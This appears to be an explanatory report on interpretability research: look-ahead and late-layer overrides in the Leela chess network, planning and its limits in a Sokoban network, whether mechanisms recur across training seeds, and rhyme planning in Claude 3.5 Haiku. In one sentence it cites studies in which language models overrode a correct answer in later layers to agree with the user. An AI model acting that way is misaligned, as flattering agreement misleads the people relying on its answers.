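Leela's ranking of moves changes so much from layer to layer that the right move might sometimes rank first by luck. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last layer's attention heads, when only that layer's other component, which transforms each square separately, has yet to run. A move that ranked first by luck would probably have lost its lead much earlier.

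The repeated look-ahead tests are more direct evidence. Patching gave the same pattern as on solved puzzles. Cutting L12H12's connection between the squares of the third and first moves again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of that gap may come from the positions rather than from weaker look-ahead.

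These results show that look-ahead is active in many forgotten puzzles, but not that it originally caused the model to rank the right move first. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection caused the right move to lose first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting both the L12H12 connection and the matching connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%.

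So the right move remained the top-ranked move in more than half of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. That is reasonable, but the full account, in which Leela looks ahead, finds the move and then discards it, has direct support in a large minority of these puzzles and is only plausible in the rest. If p.b. is right about Leela, it discards a recognised pattern rather than a calculated line, but the last layers override the move either way.

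Leela's value output also usually conflicts with its final choice. The researchers used the value output to evaluate the positions after the right move and after the move Leela chose, and the right move had the better winning chances in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the queen sacrifice example, the value output put Black's chance of winning at 99.3% after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

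The 97.0% comes from a comparison made after the first move has been played, which makes the task easier for the network. On the original position, the value output gave Black only an 8.3% chance of winning. The result shows that Leela can usually tell the two moves apart when given the positions they lead to, but not that it had already detected the win when it chose the wrong move.

### What overrides the right move

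Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 76.9% the right move is a check. In 68.3%, Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, which would be sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

To measure it, they borrowed formulas from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish that score features such as the safety of a player's king. For each legal move *m*, they calculated how much the move would change a feature's score, Δ*c*(*m*). They then averaged these changes, weighting each move by its probability π(*m*) at a given layer:

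preference = Σ π(*m*) × Δ*c*(*m*)

Suppose there are only two moves, one that improves king safety by 10 points and one that worsens it by 20. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the next layer gives them 90% and 10%, its preference is 7, so it favours moves that improve king safety more strongly. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while the late layers shifted towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

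The steering experiment tested whether this shift causes the errors. Using positions from ordinary games, the researchers calculated the activation direction that would most increase Leela's preference for a feature. They then pushed the activations along or against that direction while Leela solved puzzles. The best result came from steering at the second-to-last layer to reduce the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

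They also tried it on 10,000 general puzzles, of which Leela normally solves 88.6%. With steering, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. When they chose the strength of the push using half the puzzles and tested it on the other half, the solve rate averaged 92.4%. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that Leela had already found the moves that steering brought back. Among the general puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Leela normally fails about 1,140 of the 10,000, so if *F* of these are forgotten puzzles, then

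0.624 × *F* + 0.344 × (1,140 − *F*) = 519

which gives *F* ≈ 450. About 280 of the 519 gains were therefore forgotten puzzles, and about 240 were puzzles in which the right move had never led at any layer. Steering makes Leela bolder in general, and puzzles reward boldness. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles is what one would expect if steering removes an override, but these puzzles may also be easier to tip because the right move was already close to the top.

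Another possible explanation for forgotten puzzles is that the search Leela learned to imitate also preferred the safe move, so Leela was doing what its training rewarded. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and gave it the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed Leela towards the solution. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search result than the final output was.

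So the final layer makes Leela worse on these puzzles by the standard of its own training. When the researchers ran the network with its usual search program again, the final layer helped on puzzles that Leela solves, but the forgotten ones took more search to solve. The engine still solved the forgotten puzzles when given enough search. A network that runs without a search program has no such way to correct the error.

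Sandmann and colleagues list three main limitations. They don't describe how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran all their causal experiments on one. Stockfish's formulas are also only a stand-in for whatever Leela represents, and they evaluate only the position immediately after a move.

They also can't tell whether the override is specific to chess, specific to Leela's design, or common in neural networks, so they call their finding "an existence proof". The finding refutes the claim that a network that has worked out the right answer will always give it. It gives little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, although they cite studies of language models in which a correct answer at a middle layer was overridden in later layers, for example because the model tended to agree with the user.

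### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Sokoban is a popular test of planning because one careless move can make a level impossible.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that became very good at Sokoban. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one move to the next, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step, and had no built-in search program. Guez and colleagues argued that it plans, partly because it solved more levels when they let it run for a few extra rounds before its first move. This behavioural evidence didn't show what the network was doing with the extra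 time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design. Their levels were 10 squares by 10, including the outer walls, and had four boxes. They then trained a probe on the network's internal activations to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box from each square. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

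They then altered the activations so that the probe would read a different direction, and checked whether the agent pushed the box that way, which it did in 49.3% of cases. The agent seemed to resist changes that would get a box stuck, so they also counted how often they could redirect a box in at least one direction that avoided this. That figure was 82.5%. Jenner's team had no such result for Leela. In similar work at about the same time, Bush and colleagues also found a plan that affects the agent's moves, although they tested it on 200 simple levels they had made by hand.

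The agent's plan improves with time. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. The plans decoded by the probe at the start of these circles were worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved faster during the circles. When the researchers gave the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent apparently walks in circles to gain time to plan.

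Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plans. It keeps several grids of numbers, each assigned to a direction. In a grid for "right", a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network fills in these grids roughly as follows:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets.
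2. It extends these marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue in a straight line and turns mainly when it has to.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, a negative number appears. This spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

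To test this account, the researchers erased the information from earlier moves that the network had stored in the 59 grids that hold paths. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path grids reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also tested the third step by changing negative numbers at walls to positive ones. In one level, the network then tried to push a box through the wall.

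### Where the Sokoban plans fade

The network's planning part can process a grid of any size, but its last stage accepts only 10 × 10 grids. To test larger levels, the 2024 team replaced that stage with a simpler readout, which chose the same action as the original about 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. On a collection of levels from outside the training data, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 that fit the original limits (45%) and 64 of the 484 that were longer than 10 squares in both dimensions (13%).

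The network solved some levels with three to four times the area of any it had seen in training, but failed on most of the large ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger levels may also have more boxes and harder solutions.

A cleaner test used a long zig-zag corridor, which is easy for a person to solve. The network solved it on every grid up to 15 × 15 and failed on grids of 16 × 16 and larger, no matter how much extra time it had.

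The 2025 paper explains why. It takes a level that the network solves at 20 × 20 and enlarges it to 40 × 40. The numbers that represent the plan got weaker as the path got longer, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had needed only short paths in training, so its weights were only strong enough for those.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each new square of a path gets 0.8 times the signal strength of the previous one (an invented figure). After 10 squares the signal is at 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11 of its original strength, and after 15 squares it is at 0.04. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves the signal at 0.54 after 15 squares and 0.20 after 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises the factor to 1.12, so the signal grows with every square, which would make wrong paths very hard to erase.

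The real network is more complicated, but it behaved in much the same way. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update its internal state by 1.2, it solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25 and the enlarged level at 40 × 40. On much larger levels the plans faded again. Larger factors made the network brittle, and at 1.4 its plan for the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop while the rest of the grid changed chaotically. (The main text of the paper gives 1.4 as the factor that solved a 40 × 40 level, while the appendix gives 1.2 and shows this failure at 1.4.)

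The repair is also evidence that the explanation is right, since a researcher who didn't know how the network extends its paths would have had little reason to try it. And it shows that the planning mechanism was already present in the levels the network had failed.

Conditions other than distance also matter. The network normally takes the shorter of two paths because that path usually connects to the target first. When the researchers started it with two partly drawn paths that each had two squares left, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7. They also report that moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make the network switch plans for no good reason, which they can't explain.

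### What a correct or wrong answer says about the mechanism

In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead seems to work but the output doesn't follow it. In the large Sokoban levels, the plan never reaches from the box to the target. Someone who only counted correct answers would record both as failures and couldn't tell which problem had occurred.

Finding a mechanism isn't enough to predict behaviour. To predict Leela's move from its look-ahead, we would also need to know what else in the network influences the move and how strongly. To predict whether the Sokoban agent solves a level, we would need to know how far ahead it can plan, which we can't infer just from knowing that it plans.

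Inferring from a wrong answer that the mechanism is missing is no safer. By the calculation above, some layer had already solved about 450 of the 1,140 general puzzles that Leela failed, or roughly 40%. A researcher would make this mistake by concluding that Leela can't look ahead because it chose quiet moves when given a set of queen sacrifices, or that the Sokoban network can't plan because it failed a 16 × 16 zig-zag. A wrong answer is weak evidence against the mechanism, because a network without it would probably fail more often, but only examining the network's internals can show whether the mechanism was missing, broken or overridden.

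### What a robustness claim must specify

Besides naming its conditions, a robustness claim has to say what counts as a failure and what the failure rate is. The results so far show how much the rate depends on the other two:

| What changes | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, general puzzles | An earlier layer solves the puzzle but the output doesn't | About 5% of puzzles that any layer solves |
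| Leela, hard puzzles that passed the filter | The same | 27% of solved and forgotten puzzles together |
| Sokoban, new levels within the original limits | The agent doesn't solve the level | 55% |
| Sokoban, levels longer than 10 squares both ways | The same | 87% |
| Sokoban, zig-zags up to 15 × 15 | The same | 0% |
| Sokoban, zig-zags from 16 × 16 | The same | 100% of those tested |

The first two rows use the same network and almost the same definition of failure, but their rates differ by a factor of more than five because the puzzles are different. In the Sokoban rows, the 55% includes errors by the simplified readout, so the 87% can be interpreted only by comparing it with the 55%. Any failure rate under new conditions should be compared with the rate under familiar conditions.

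The choice of measure matters just as much. For Leela, one could test whether the probe still finds the third move, whether cutting the connection in L12H12 still lowers the probability of the right move, or whether Leela plays the right move. On the forgotten puzzles, the first two tests give broadly the same results as on solved puzzles, but Leela fails the third every time by definition. A team that reported only the first two could truthfully say that look-ahead had survived, and readers might easily conclude that Leela still plays well.

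A test without any failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* randomly chosen positions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls to about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*, so 300 positions without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of around 1%. The calculation applies only to the kind of position sampled. The Sokoban network could have passed any number of zig-zag tests up to 15 × 15 and would still have failed at 16 × 16.

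## Asking whether other training runs learn the same mechanism

If Leela's developers repeated its training with a different seed, they would get a network with different parameters that probably played about as well. Finding look-ahead in the first network doesn't show whether the second would have it. Findings from one network would apply to others only if networks trained on similar tasks learned similar mechanisms, an idea researchers call the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is something a network represents, such as a curve in an image, and a circuit is a group of connected components that performs a computation.

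They offered this as speculation, but many research plans depend on it. If it were true in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in every new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

In its strictest form, the hypothesis turns an existence claim into a universal one. Suppose that any two networks of kind *K* either both have mechanism *M* or both lack it. Then

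if ∃*n* ∈ *K*: *M(n)*, then ∀*n* ∈ *K*: *M(n)*

If all networks learned the same mechanisms, either every network would have a given mechanism or none would, and checking one network would settle which. The claim that networks learn "analogous" mechanisms is weaker. If it is true, finding look-ahead in one network makes it more likely in others, but we can only learn how much more likely from data on other networks.

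### Single patients in neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists argued about the same premise in the 1980s. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, Caramazza (1986) defended studying single patients with brain injuries to learn how the normal mind works. If a patient can still read "table" after an injury but can't read made-up words such as "blick", that patient's mind must handle the two kinds of word at least partly separately, since otherwise the injury would have affected both. This is an existence claim about one mind. Concluding that everybody reads this way requires assuming that all normal minds share the same basic structure.

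Caramazza also had to assume that an injury changes the mind only locally and leaves the rest organised as before. Ablation experiments on networks rely on a similar assumption. Backup heads violate it because they partly take over when researchers remove the usual heads.

*Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, a later critique, objects that a patient's unusual pattern of abilities may have nothing to do with how brains are generally organised, because the patient may have been unusual before the injury. Defenders of single-patient studies replied that the rest of cognitive psychology needs the universality assumption too, since an average over a hundred volunteers describes "the mind" only if the volunteers' minds work alike. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, considered the choice between single patients and groups unprofitable and thought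 it more useful to ask how best to form abstractions from either.

### Why the premise is easier to test in networks

Researchers can examine a neural network before they damage it, and can train it again to see whether it learns the same mechanism. Neuropsychologists can rarely examine patients before their injuries, and they can't raise the same person twice to see whether the same mind results. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every parameter and activation as a network learns, and can repeat experiments unusually easily.

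Researchers can study a network before and after an ablation, undo the ablation, and then train a second network with only the random seed changed. Any internal differences between the two networks must come from the random choices in training. Researchers can then vary the training data or the number of layers, one at a time. The main obstacles are the cost of training and that developers rarely release versions of a model trained with different seeds.

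### What counts as the same mechanism

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) raises two questions that anyone who generalises from one network has to answer: which population of networks should the finding apply to, and in what respect should the mechanism be the same across them?

The population could be all networks trained with Leela's recipe from different random seeds, all transformers trained on chess, or all transformers. Trott describes a trained network by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and researchers could define the population by any of these. They have no agreed principles for defining it or for choosing a representative sample from it.

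The second question is difficult because some descriptions of a mechanism can't carry over to another network. In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in a small language model track noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this after retraining. Likewise, the head number of L12H12 in Leela has no meaning in another network, though its layer number might.

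Trott proposes five respects in which two mechanisms might correspond. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical retrained Leela.

| Respect | Two mechanisms correspond if | In a retrained Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Patching the third move's target square again lowers support for the winning first move |
| Position | They are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | That square again matters most around layers 10 and 11 of 15 |
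| Time of emergence | They appear at a similar point in training | Look-ahead appears after a similar number of training examples |
| Relation to other parts | They connect to similar components | Some head again carries information from the third move's square to the first move's |
| Place in weight space | Their parameters form similar patterns | That head's parameters resemble those of L12H12 |

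Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement, since two mechanisms that do different jobs can't be the same. Similarity in the other respects strengthens the case. The best example so far is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict the token that followed it. Researchers have found that induction heads in language models of various sizes appear at a similar stage of training, sit at similar relative depths and depend on the same kind of partner head.

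A second network could look ahead without having anything like Leela's head L12H12, so someone who searched only for a copy of that head would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't look ahead.

### Nine seeds at four sizes

Trott compared training runs in two of these respects, timing and position, for a much simpler mechanism. The developers of the Pythia language models released nine seeds at each of several sizes, along with copies saved during training. Trott searched four of these sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) for "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it.

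For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is its average attention to the previous token:

*R*(*h*) = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

Here *A*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that the head gives to token *j* when processing token *i*. In a four-token sentence with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the preceding tokens, the score is 0.8. Trott ran each network on ten English stories at 16 stages of training and tracked the score of its best head.

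Strong 1-back attention appeared at around step 1,000 in all four model sizes, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The correlation between two networks' curves averaged 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

The position of the heads varied more. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little consistency overall.

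A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that start low, rise steeply once and then level off will correlate strongly unless they rise at very different times. The comparison also uses the best head in each network, so it shows when some head reaches a high score but doesn't match particular heads across networks. Trott measured where the heads attend, but not whether the network uses the information they retrieve.

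Trott chose 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token, because they are simple and obviously useful. Trott reasoned that if researchers can't generalise about these, they can't generalise about much. A language model can hardly do without the previous word, but a chess network might play well with heuristics alone, so whether it learns look-ahead could vary more between seeds.

### Attention heads in retrained language models

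In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared whole sets of attention heads instead of looking for one kind. They trained 26 types of small language model with 2 to 12 layers, making 50 copies of most types and 5 of each 12-layer type. Copies of the same type differed only in their random seed.

For each head in one copy, the researchers recorded its attention weights on 100 prompts and found the head with the most similar weights in the same layer of each other copy. The head's score is the average of these similarities. A score of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same attention pattern.

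In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and their drop in score was larger in deeper models. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. The score isn't the share of heads that recur, because it always uses the best match among several candidates, and even unrelated heads may have partly similar attention patterns.

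In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. L12H12 is in layer 12 of Leela's 15, or 80% of the way through. Leela isn't a language model, so its heads may behave differently, but these results are a reason not to expect an exact copy of L12H12 in another seed.

Agreement also depended on the training procedure. Using AdamW, a standard method that keeps parameters from growing too large, made the heads of deeper models clearly more stable while leaving their accuracy at predicting text almost unchanged. So no single figure describes how similar seeds are, even for models of the same design.

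Bali and colleagues found much more agreement in the activations that the heads read from and add to. They used a different similarity score for this comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that networks can build up similar information while dividing the work differently among their heads. If so, the finding that the third move's square matters in Leela might carry over to other seeds better than the finding about one particular head.

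### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Attention patterns show where heads attend, but models trained from different seeds can also differ in which heads determine the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They paired each prompt with one that repeats the other name, so that the right answer is "John". They then copied the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last word from the second prompt into the first. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John".

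A model's circuit size here means the number of attention heads in the smallest set that succeeds in more than 90% of cases. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 heads, needed three. Five other models with the same architecture each needed only two, and in each of them exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. All six models answered between 98.9% and 99.8% of the prompts correctly, so nobody could have told from their answers which one needed three heads.

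GPT-2 small's training data or procedure, and not just its seed, might explain why it needed three heads instead of two, because OpenAI trained it separately from the five other models. Those five share one recipe and differ from one another only in their seeds. When He and colleagues applied a stricter threshold, requiring success in more than 95% of cases, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three, which is evidence that the seed alone can change the number.

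Even this may exaggerate the difference. If the best pair succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, a 95% threshold gives the first a circuit size of two and the second a size of at least three, although the pairs are almost equally good. In one of the five models, the circuit size at this threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The model seems unlikely to have switched to another algorithm and back.

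He and colleagues also trained 30 small networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 did this simple task perfectly, but they differed in how many internal units they needed to carry the answer. At the 90% threshold, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

### Differences that may come from the description

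Some of the apparent differences between networks trained from different random seeds may arise because the networks store the same information along different directions in their activations. Suppose one network stores "the king is safe" along one direction and "White is ahead" along another, and a second network stores both facts along directions rotated by 40 degrees from those. A tool built for the first network would give wrong results on the second.

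*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that rotation explains most of the difference between nine training runs of Pythia-70m that used different random seeds. On one run's activations, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. When applied to the other runs, it reconstructed most activations less accurately than guessing their average would have. After McCann rotated the other runs' activations to line up with the first run's, the autoencoder captured 85% to 99% of their variation.

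A high percentage after rotation doesn't show that two networks share the same features. In a smaller network that McCann studied alongside Pythia, the tool captured 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. A more direct test is whether a feature becomes active on the same inputs in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is a real improvement but far from a match.

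McCann also tested whether the effect of removing a component from one seed of the smaller network predicted the effect of removing the corresponding component from another seed. Even after alignment, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, below the 0.99 target McCann had set in advance. So rotation removes much of the difference in how the seeds store information, but this doesn't show that corresponding components have the same function.

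Researchers who repeat the Leela experiments on another network can largely avoid the problem of coordinates by training a new probe on that network. They would need McCann's kind of alignment only if they wanted to apply the old probe to the new network.

Other differences may come from the method used to find circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models, where the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They used an automatic method that removes connections one at a time to test them, and keeps those that seem necessary for the task. Repeating this with common and rare tokens gave 75 circuits, and even two runs on the same kind of token in the same model could give different connections.

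The circuits nevertheless did the same job. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above the smallest size, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in six networks where ablation had already shown that the two rules used different components.

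Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and repeated the search within each model rather than comparing seeds. Their result still matters for comparing seeds, because if two searches of the same network can return different circuits, finding different circuits in two seeds may not mean the networks differ. Researchers should first measure how much the circuits vary within one network. The counts by He and colleagues avoid this problem because they tested each head individually and every pair of heads, without using a search algorithm to select them.

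A coarser description can also hide differences. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim like "both networks use information about future squares" is more likely to hold across seeds than a claim about particular heads, but it is less informative about how either network works.

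### Why an existence claim costs only as much as its best example

He et al. also worked out how many experiments a claim about circuits requires. "At most three heads are enough" is an existence claim, since it is true if at least one set of up to three heads passes the threshold. To support it, researchers need to find one such set, which He et al. call a witness. The number of experiments needed depends on how far the best witness is above the threshold.

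Each trial is one patching experiment on a randomly chosen pair of prompts, and it either succeeds or fails. If the best set succeeds with probability μ and the threshold is τ, the average number of trials needed to certify the claim with an error rate of at most α is at least

ln(1/α) / *D*

For trials of this kind,

*D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

*D* measures how much an average trial helps to distinguish the best set from one that only just reaches the threshold. With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, it gives these minimum costs:

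| Success rate of the best set | Distance above the threshold | *D* | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 points | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 5 points | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 91% | 1 point | 0.00057 | About 5,200 |

Establishing the claim takes about 29 times as much testing at 1 point from the threshold as at 5 points, because close to the threshold the amount of testing needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance. In the GPT-2 models and one of the small networks, the actual tests took 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

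With a suitable test, the weaker sets add little work, because the extra work is proportional only to the logarithm of the number of candidates. To support a universal claim such as "no smaller set is enough", however, researchers have to rule out every smaller set. In later tests on seven larger language models, ruling out all of a model's single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

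If researchers try many sets on the same prompts and report the one that scores highest, some sets will pass by luck. In simulations, He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. Relying on the best score alone supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own test, which accounts for the search across many sets, supported none of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

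This result is about sets of heads within one network, but similar reasoning applies to the claim that some chess network looks ahead. Confirming one clear case takes little work, no matter how many other networks remain unexamined.

### How much several training runs say about the share

Suppose now that researchers train *n* networks independently from one recipe and find the mechanism in all of them. If the true share of runs that produce it is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*^*n*. A 95% confidence interval conventionally leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of *p* for which

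*p*^*n* = 0.025, or *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

If all *n* networks tested have the mechanism, the 95% confidence interval for the share of training runs that learn it has a lower limit of 0.025^(1/*n*), because any smaller share would produce *n* successes out of *n* less than 2.5% of the time. If none of the *n* networks has the mechanism, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

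| Number of runs | Lower limit if all have the mechanism | Upper limit if none has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 66% | 34% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |

For large *n*, the upper limit is close to 3.7/*n*. The 3/*n* rule for failure rates gives a slightly smaller upper limit, such as 6% for 50 runs, because it puts the full 5% chance of error at one end of the interval.

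Finding the mechanism in one network is therefore compatible with almost any share of training runs producing it. Even if nine out of nine networks had it, a third of training runs could still fail to produce it. Most real results will probably be mixed. Ten of the 30 small networks that He and colleagues trained needed only two units, so the estimated share is 33%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 53%.

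These limits assume that the test correctly identifies the mechanism in each network. If it detects look-ahead in only 60% of the networks that have it, all nine tests will be positive only about 1% of the time (0.6^9 ≈ 0.01), even if every run learns look-ahead. A mixed result would then be weak evidence that some runs didn't learn it.

Testing more seeds also wouldn't answer p.b.'s objection. Nine positive results would show that nine networks use information about future squares, but not that any of them works through the moves.

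### Why seeds of one recipe are not a sample of neural networks

The limits in the table apply to runs of the training recipe the researchers used. Nine seeds of Leela would share its architecture, its training data and the search results it learned to imitate. Testing them would provide a lot of evidence about whether the random choices in training matter, but none about what would happen if anything else in the recipe changed.

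Suppose a mechanism appears in all nine seeds of each of four recipes. Treating the 36 networks as independent would give a lower limit of 0.025^(1/36), or 90%, on the share of networks that learn the mechanism. But if a recipe almost always determines whether its networks learn it, nine seeds of one recipe provide little more information than one seed. *n* is then 4, the number of recipes, and the lower limit on the share of recipes that produce the mechanism is 40%.

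Even 40% would be justified only if the four recipes were a random sample from the population of interest. The four sizes in Trott's study share an architecture family and training data, so they are far from a random sample of language models. Trott adds that the models available to researchers aren't representative of possible models either, because people build them for particular commercial or scientific purposes. Training more seeds of each model would not make the sample more representative.

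Researchers can still make progress by defining a narrower population, such as transformers with 10 to 20 layers trained on human chess games. They could vary the number of layers, the data and the seed, and sample from the combinations. A finding about that population would be modest but useful, and if look-ahead appeared in only some combinations, the pattern would suggest what causes it.

### Look-ahead in other Leela networks

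The main studies of look-ahead in Leela don't provide such a sample, because they all tested it on the same network. Their agreement makes the measurements more trustworthy, but they still provide a sample of only one network (*n* = 1) for estimating the share that learn look-ahead, so the lower limit is 2.5%. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but that doesn't show that look-ahead found the right moves in all of them. It is unclear whether anyone has tested for look-ahead across Leela networks.

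Much of the work could follow the original experiments. The researchers would have to filter the puzzles again for each new network, because the original set contains only puzzles that the first network solves. They would also have to check all the heads for one that does what L12H12 does in the first network. If four retrained networks all showed the same effects, those four would support a lower limit of 40% on the share of training runs with this recipe that learn the mechanism.

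Using networks that the Leela project has already released would take much less compute than training new ones, but the released networks are not independent runs. The network in these studies learned from an earlier network's searches, and this kind of training can pass habits from one generation to the next. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained separately at Google DeepMind would be a more informative second case than another Leela network.

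## Testing many language models after one: the case of rhyme planning

All the main studies of look-ahead in Leela used the same network, whereas a similar claim about language models has been tested in several. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans its rhymes. Five later studies tested other models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One calls planning "a universal mechanism", while another concludes that it "is not universal". These studies directly test whether language models plan ahead, a claim that Jenner and colleagues had declined to make from their chess result.

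### Planning and improvisation in one couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Anthropic explains in an account for general readers, the second line had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense.

A language model could write a rhyming line by improvising, writing one word after another and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end. It could also plan, choosing a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it starts the line and then writing words that lead there. Both methods could produce the same line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation.

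The researchers examined the model with a transcoder, a separately trained stand-in for the components that transform each position on its own. It breaks the activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the earlier words as well as the ending.

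In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that he and others later tried to extend. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", repeating this at each position in the prompt. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether their transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

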